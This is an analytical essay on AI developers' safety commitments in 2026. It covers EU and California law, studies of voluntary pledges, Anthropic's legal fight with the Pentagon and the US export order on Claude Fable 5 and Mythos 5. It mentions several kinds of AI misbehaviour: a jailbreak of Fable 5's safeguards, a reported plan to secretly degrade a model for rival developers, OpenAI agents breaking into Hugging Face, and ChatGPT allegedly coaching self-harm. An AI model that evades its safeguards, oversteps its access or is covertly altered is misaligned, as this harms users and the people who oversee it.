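The third pledge is tied to the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them, publish a summary of the training material and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

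Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not release them from the law. The EU's AI Act gives a formal presumption of compliance only to companies that follow official European technical standards, so UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* slightly overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a presumption of compliance. The law does require the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory that breaks the rules may receive a smaller one.

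OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act's requirements. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

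UGGC Avocats reported that the Commission had announced stricter checks on companies that had not signed the code. For the first year, until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission could not fine any company under these rules, whether or not it had signed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

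The European Commission's AI Office used its new investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within a month of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information, one of which asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

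The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training material nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. A developer that refused to sign the code would still have avoided these requests if it had published its summary and talked to the office. Officials seem to have treated cooperative companies better, but a company could cooperate without making a grand commitment to safety.

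The requests are an early step in an investigation and do not mean a company has broken the law. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The recipients of the safety requests are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has faced the stricter checks. Models on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply, so refusal could hurt a company more later.

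Signing has not protected companies from scrutiny either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents. How the Commission treats their answers will show whether their commitments have earned them any trust.

### Do voluntary promises weaken support for laws?

Developers might gain more from a pledge by persuading people that no law is necessary. The best-known evidence that companies can do this comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials.

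Malhotra (2019) explains the method with the example of plastic packaging. Participants first said how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary alternative and answered again. The versions of this alternative varied in how much recycled material companies promised to use (30% or 70%) and how many companies in the industry took part (half or all).

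Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less eager for strict regulation. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. In Malhotra's simulations, supporters of regulation had the advantage in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. When every company joined, a demanding programme reduced this to 4% and a weak one to 16%. An industry could therefore get about four-fifths of the political benefit of a demanding programme from a weak one, if every company joined.

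The White House accord of 2026 resembles that weak but broad programme, since it has many leading signatories and no penalties. If people react to AI as they did to packaging, the accord could reduce pressure for a law even if the companies change little.

Later experiments cast doubt on how strong this effect is. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) tested real corporate ESG (environmental, social and governance) programmes on more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the US population. In the first study, participants who read about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste thought better of the company, but their support for a law on returning bottles did not measurably change. Coca-Cola also did not become noticeably better at persuading them to support or oppose the law.

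For the second study, the researchers chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 among participants who read about Walmart's efforts to limit these insecticides. These participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support for one. They also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support. The two effects largely cancelled out.

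Kim and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier experiment, in which a whole industry took action. They found no effect in the full sample, but among participants who correctly understood what the companies were doing, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points.

This is good reason to doubt that a company's pledge will do much to turn the general public against regulation. It is weaker evidence about legislators and regulators, because the later studies tested only ordinary Americans. The researchers say they did not test whether voluntary programmes make companies more credible when they lobby officials directly. The 2018 experiment with government officials is still more relevant to that question, though it concerned the environment.

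No one appears to have repeated these experiments for AI. The closest study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people in seven countries to choose between sets of AI rules. On average they preferred safety to innovation. They also preferred government authority to private authority, except for AI in the workplace, where they had no clear preference between the two. Trust in technology companies made no significant difference to their support for regulation, which is some evidence against the idea that a trusted company can talk the public out of supporting a law.

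American polls had similar results. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of questions may be biased. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, a survey of more than 1,600 people, found that Americans trusted the government twice as much as they trusted Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe.

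None of these surveys compared people who had heard about the companies' promises with people who had not. Support for regulation might have been even higher if the companies had promised nothing. A researcher could find out by showing the accord to half the participants and then asking everyone about compulsory testing.

Pledges can also affect the law by giving opponents of regulation an argument. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) presents company frameworks as an alternative to state laws, on the grounds that Google can change its policy without a slow public rule-making process and can test safeguards on far more people than live in a small state. The comparison is fair on speed, but companies can also weaken their policies just as quickly.

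*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises the danger that effective private rules could, over time, stop governments from developing their own expertise in AI. But it also notes that insurers have sometimes developed a safety measure and then lobbied for a law to make it compulsory, as they did with the airbag. AI developers have lobbied both for and against AI bills.

### When a promise becomes a duty

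A voluntary promise can gain legal force without new legislation. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford points out that if, for example, most developers test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, a developer that skips the test will have a harder time defending itself. This could affect even companies that made no such promise, because the court would consider the whole industry's practice.

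The rule can also protect an industry whose usual practice is careless. American courts have long accounted for this by treating common practice as evidence, but not as decisive. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radio receivers that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had such receivers. An AI developer could likewise lose a case even if all its rivals had been equally careless.

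A person suing under this rule would still have to show that the missing precaution led to the harm, which could be difficult if nobody fully understands why a model's safeguards failed. Consumer protection law offers another route. The US Federal Trade Commission has for years treated broken privacy promises as a deceptive business practice, and it could in principle treat false safety claims the same way.

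California has gone further by making some of these promises mandatory. Its Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes a duty to follow a published safety framework, which applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any important change within 30 days.

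Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the law also requires developers to address recognised standards and industry best practice in their frameworks. When companies voluntarily agree on a precaution, they therefore help set the standard by which the public will judge every developer's framework.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The National Law Review reports that large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and that companies may not punish employees who report safety risks. These employees may be the state's best source of information, because outsiders cannot tell from reading a developer's safety framework whether the developer follows it.

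A false or misleading statement can itself break the law. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and says only California's attorney general can bring a case. This is a small sum for the largest developers. At the sales rate it reported for October 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be roughly $2.4 billion on the same sales. The California penalty alone is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain much from breaking its word, though penalties for many separate violations could add up, and a court ruling that the company lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

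The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, mainly over the company's conduct rather than its promises. The case may therefore do little to settle how precise a safety framework has to be, or when an optimistic statement becomes misleading.

Until courts answer those questions, the law gives developers a reason to word their commitments vaguely. A company risks a penalty if it promises to stop training at a particular threshold and then carries on, but it is much harder to show that it broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Legislators could reduce this problem by setting some of the thresholds and tests themselves, but they would then have to update the law as models change. As a first step, California requires its technology department to recommend revisions every year.

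## Do governments turn against developers that warn of danger?

Safety commitments did not protect Anthropic, the developer best known for its caution, from the US government in 2026. In February the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors, and in June it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models.

A developer that warns of danger can get into trouble with a government in two ways. Officials may believe the warning and restrict the product, or they may resent the conditions the developer puts on its use and punish the company for insisting on them. The government's treatment of rival developers should show which is happening. Officials who believe the warning would probably restrict every model with the same dangerous ability, while officials who resent the conditions would probably leave alone rivals that set fewer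 conditions.

### The quarrel over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic let the Department of War, also known as the Pentagon, use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person in control. The Pentagon accepted these limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

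In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contracts for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Meanwhile, the disagreement became public as Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" term, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI.

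Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for companies considered a danger to national security, which lets officials exclude them from sensitive government work. Or he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

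Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

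The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic much more than losing the Pentagon's own business did. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

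### The government's case and the company's

The government's main argument is that the law already limits what the military may do, and that within those limits, decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a company that forbids some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the Pentagon in court. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

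Officials also worried about reliability, since a commander needs to know in advance whether a system will follow instructions. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, an arrangement that a military planner could reasonably dislike. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

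Anthropic's objections were partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. In surveillance, Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, and AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, believing that giving up these limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

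Some of the government's factual claims did not hold up in the California lawsuit. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. The government's worry about future models is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic trains each new version and could train it to refuse certain tasks.

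Anthropic gave some grounds for that worry in June with a short-lived plan to secretly make Fable 5 less helpful to rival developers. Thompson argued in Stratechery that the plan showed Anthropic could and would silently alter its models to suit its policies. But the designation came three months earlier, so the plan cannot have been a reason for it.

Nobody disputed the government's right to buy AI from someone else, and its arguments are good reasons to do so, but they are much weaker reasons to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

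### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under one of the laws. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the challenge to the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April it refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and thought the financial risk to one company was relatively limited.

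On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company 2–1 on 25 September. The table compares the rulings, using Lin's order, MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

| | Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
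| Meaning of "supply chain risk" | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system | A supplier might deny or limit functions the government needs, even without ill intent |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fairness of the procedure | Unfair, because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Fair, because Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the decision |
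| Result | Permanent injunction | Designation remains in force |

The disagreement about motive matters most for other developers. Lin relied on the timing of the penalties and on officials' words. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also announced its penalties the day after Amodei publicly refused, before completing the formal process for finding a risk.

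The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and its designation as a supply-chain risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court's April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), had already named Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as the impetus. The timing supports this explanation. Anthropic had warned about AI for years while the government gave it clearances and contracts, and the trouble began only when it refused a term that Hegseth wanted in every AI contract.

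Anthropic probably lost the Pentagon's business because of its refusal, and the government probably went so much further because of the public argument. Anthropic's warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe play little part in either explanation. Politics may have contributed too. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei blamed the company's support for AI regulation and its failure to support Trump, as well as the limits themselves. Months earlier, David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

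The D.C. Circuit's ruling could affect any supplier that limits what the military does with its product. The majority held that the label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection would also qualify for the label.

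The ruling makes it riskier for a developer to promise that customers will not use its models in certain ways. The developer can still promise to test its models or delay their release without restricting the Pentagon.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

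Michael was still defending the designation on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In the television interview described in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are wider than the two in Lin's account of the negotiations. If Michael's description is accurate, the Pentagon had a stronger practical reason to look elsewhere. According to the same report, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

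### The June export directive

Officials' response to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looks more like a government taking a danger seriously. Both came from the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable to the general public with safeguards against misuse and offered Mythos to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Checking nationality would have been difficult because many people reach Claude through other companies' software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access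 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, previously known weaknesses. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

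Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Testers from the company, the American and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding one. Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find one eventually. It argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

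Thompson reported that the jailbreak had apparently come to light through Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. White House officials suggested that Anthropic's leaders had been too casual about a legitimate security concern, and the company called the order a misunderstanding. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, less than three weeks after imposing them.

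Anthropic had helped to make the order seem reasonable. In April it had withheld Mythos Preview, an earlier version, from the public because of its hacking ability. By the company's own account, safeguards made it acceptable to release such a model. An official who believed Anthropic and then heard that someone had got past the safeguards had an obvious reason for alarm. Thompson notes that critics asked why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

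Anthropic answered that it wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. That position is consistent, but a company that publicly calls its product dangerous cannot count on officials to wait for a process that Congress has not created.

The government also had its own information about the models. Its testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch, and some agencies had reportedly used Mythos since April. In May, Michael had called Mythos's hacking ability "a separate national security moment", distinct from the quarrel over military use. Officials might therefore have acted even if Anthropic had said nothing alarming in public.

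If officials had been worried only about the ability Anthropic described, they should have restricted GPT-5.5 too, assuming it could do the same things. That claim came from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it. Officials may have singled out Anthropic because of its warnings or the earlier quarrel, or they may have feared that the bypass could unlock abilities GPT-5.5 lacked. On the public evidence, the reported bypass best explains why the government acted when it did, and Anthropic's warnings probably made officials quicker to assume the danger was serious.

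### What Anthropic told investors about retaliation

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its leaders' public positions could have political consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions. Selective enforcement means applying a rule to one company while overlooking similar conduct by others. It is hard to prove because the company may have broken the rule. Visa decisions matter to a developer that recruits researchers from many countries.

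The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because, like the rest of the document, it went through legal review. A chief executive who says in an interview that he has suffered for his principles may be trying to look brave, but the same claim in a prospectus gives investors a reason to pay less for the company's shares.

Anthropic's prospectus does not prove that the government retaliates against warnings, or that it will. Companies often list remote risks in a prospectus as a precaution, and Anthropic gave no probabilities. It had already lost government business, so omitting procurement from the listed risks would have been hard to defend, whatever its lawyers thought had caused the loss. When it published the prospectus in October, Anthropic was asking the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its retaliation claim, so telling investors that its leaders' statements carried no political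 risk would have undermined its case.

### Warnings as evidence in court

Opponents outside government can also use a company's warnings against it. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. The groups are the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their current best.

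The groups rely on California's law against unfair competition, which they say the companies break by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. They also cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). To show that they have been affected themselves, the groups say the danger has forced them to divert resources from other work (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

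The executives' warnings help the groups argue that the companies know about the danger. The complaint cites Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Elon Musk's warning in 2023 of "civilization destruction", and Amodei's estimate that there is a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". It also cites a filing made to the US securities regulator two days earlier, in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

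An executive's estimate is good evidence that he took the danger seriously, but not of how large the danger is. A judge would also have to decide whether a possible future catastrophe can justify stopping a company's work under this law. The groups have stronger evidence of actual harm in recent incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They could have cited those incidents even if no executive had spoken about the danger.

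Reassuring the public also carries legal risk, though a company's lawyers might conclude from this case that its leaders should stop talking about catastrophe. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A developer that knows of a danger may get into more trouble for denying it than for admitting it.

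Opponents can also use a company's warnings against it in disputes about other subjects. When the America First Policy Institute urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the military case, it cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier models, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

### Did quieter or more compliant developers do better?

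The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, Altman and Amodei, both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, yet OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on the day the government cut Anthropic off. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in the deal was "safety theater", but that is a rival's opinion, and Lin's order does not describe the contract's terms. The Pentagon evidently found the terms acceptable, which suggests that the terms a company offers matter more than its warnings about extinction.

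Musk had also warned that AI could destroy civilisation, and his company faced no comparable blacklisting. But OpenAI, Musk's company and Anthropic differ in their politics and their relations with the administration, so comparing the three cannot isolate the effect of the contract terms.

State governments took OpenAI to court even though it had reached an agreement with the Pentagon. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, and California sued in November. These states were reacting mainly to alleged harm, and keeping quiet about risks does not protect a developer from such claims.

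Meta's leaders have warned about extinction much less than Anthropic's, but the advocacy groups sued Meta anyway. Having said less may still help Meta if the case goes ahead, because the groups would have fewer warnings from its leaders to quote.

Warnings have sometimes led to cooperation, and Anthropic is again the clearest example. Before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, it briefed senior officials at several agencies about the model's hacking ability. It later gave government partners access and helped them secure important software, at no charge to national security customers. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials held talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Around that time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. Only weeks earlier, NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's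 services on Trump's orders.

Lin's injunction had removed a legal obstacle by then, and the officials were getting a powerful tool as well as a warning. Even so, they could act on the briefing by using the model to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker did. Anthropic's limits on military use gave the Pentagon no such benefit.

The cooperation continued after Anthropic lost at the D.C. Circuit. Four days after the ruling, Trump, who had called Anthropic "radical left" in February, signed the White House accord on AI safety alongside the company. The Pentagon kept its designation of Anthropic in place.

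## Are warnings and calls for regulation self-serving?

A company that warns of danger and then asks for regulation raises two suspicions. The first is that it wants publicity, because calling a product too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. The second is that it wants to hold back competitors, because rules may burden small companies more than large ones. Critics often make both charges, but each needs its own evidence, because a company could exaggerate the danger of its product while opposing all regulation, or describe the danger accurately while backing rules that happen to benefit it.

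### Danger as an advertisement

A customer who hears that a model can break into computers also learns that it is very good with code. The developer gets credit for both ability and caution, and outsiders cannot test the claim while the model stays private. But withholding a product normally loses sales, so the charge that such warnings are self-serving is most plausible when the company has nothing ready to sell or lacks the computing power to serve many customers.

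The original example is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI said the model could write fluent paragraphs from a short prompt, and warned that people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but withheld the full version with 1.5 billion, along with the training data and code. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while making its results impossible to reproduce.

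OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When Sarah Kreps and her colleagues at Cornell asked readers to rate the credibility of the model's text, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, so the danger was real but much smaller than the publicity had suggested. Withholding the model also achieved little, because two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy in August using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

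OpenAI gave up almost nothing by waiting, because it had no commercial product. It set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement and received $1 billion from Microsoft that July, so the attention came at a useful time, though nobody has shown that the attention influenced the investment. However, OpenAI called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

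Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to a few dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic made models of this class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards.

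This time outsiders found a good deal of evidence to support the warning. The British AI Security Institute reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute cautioned that no one was defending the network. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in its Firefox browser. But the security company AISLE found that small, freely available models could recognise some of the same flaws when given the relevant piece of code. Finding that piece among millions of lines and building a working attack is harder, so AISLE's result narrows Anthropic's claim without refuting it.

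The ability was real, but within weeks the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, and OpenAI sold that model to the public. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei says the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems. The April announcement also persuaded officials. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the Trump administration's attitude to that announcement, before which the administration had mostly dismissed concerns about AI and national security.

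Mythos Preview was still good publicity. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites it as proof that AI models are now tools of national strategic importance, a flattering claim about his own company's product. A warning can be just as effective as marketing when it is true. The comparison with GPT-2 suggests judging such warnings by what the company lost by holding the model back and whether independent testers could examine it. Anthropic lost months of general sales and gave independent testers access. OpenAI had little to lose in 2019, and its warning was mostly about what people might do with later, better models.

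Critics also call delays in training self-serving. Anthropic has postponed work on its next model by at least six weeks, and a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) accuses it of missing a deadline and presenting the failure as restraint. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause, and that more than 100 additional employees are due to move to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from an announcement whether the model was otherwise ready to train, though METR's team inside the company might be able to.

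### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators to serve a regulated company instead of the public. In October 2025 Clark published an essay describing AI as something "grown" that its makers do not fully understand. The White House adviser David Sacks accused him of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups.

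Amodei replied within days that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Anthropic had supported, exempted businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply answers the claim that the law would overwhelm startups with paperwork, but it does not show that Anthropic gains nothing from regulation, because startups that train their own frontier models are its rivals rather than its customers.

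Critics had made the same accusation in 2023. That May, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models, but urged it to spare small companies. In the autumn Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an advocate of models that anyone can download, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said large companies were stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. LeCun and Ng both had a professional stake in open models, and Sacks had one in the administration's policy.

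Academic critics focus less on motive. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued that licensing would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the market in a few companies, whatever its supporters intended. In interviews that Kevin Wei and colleagues published in 2024, 17 experts on AI policy also worried about capture, but they mainly feared that companies would use their influence to get weak rules or none, whereas Sacks feared they would use it to get strict ones. Both outcomes would count as capture, so critics can accuse a developer of seeking capture and mean opposite things.

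In a newer version of the charge, Hot Air argues that Amodei's proposals would have auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic supervise AI companies. Lawmakers could address this worry by having a public agency choose and pay the auditors.

### How fixed costs favour large companies

Some costs of obeying a rule, such as lawyers, an audit and a written safety framework, are about the same for every company. A hypothetical rule might cost every developer $20 million a year, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

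| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | None |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company may have to close, while the largest would hardly notice the expense. The largest might even come out ahead. Say it picks up half the customers of each $100 million rival that closes, and keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Each closure then brings it $10 million:

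gain from the rule = number of rivals that close × $10 million − $20 million

If a large company breaks even on a law when two rivals close and profits when three do, it could rationally lobby for that law even though complying costs it money.

With the exemption, no small rival has to close, so the largest company pays $20 million and gets nothing in return. Revenue thresholds are therefore a strong reply to the usual form of the capture charge. They offer less protection to a mid-sized challenger, which still pays about 80 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company does. The exemption also penalises growth at the threshold, since a developer whose sales rise from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in revenue but has to pay $20 million.

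In practice, compliance costs are not entirely fixed, since a company with ten frontier models has more to test than a company with one. But a rule that delays each release by months may still hurt a challenger, for example if its investors will not wait.

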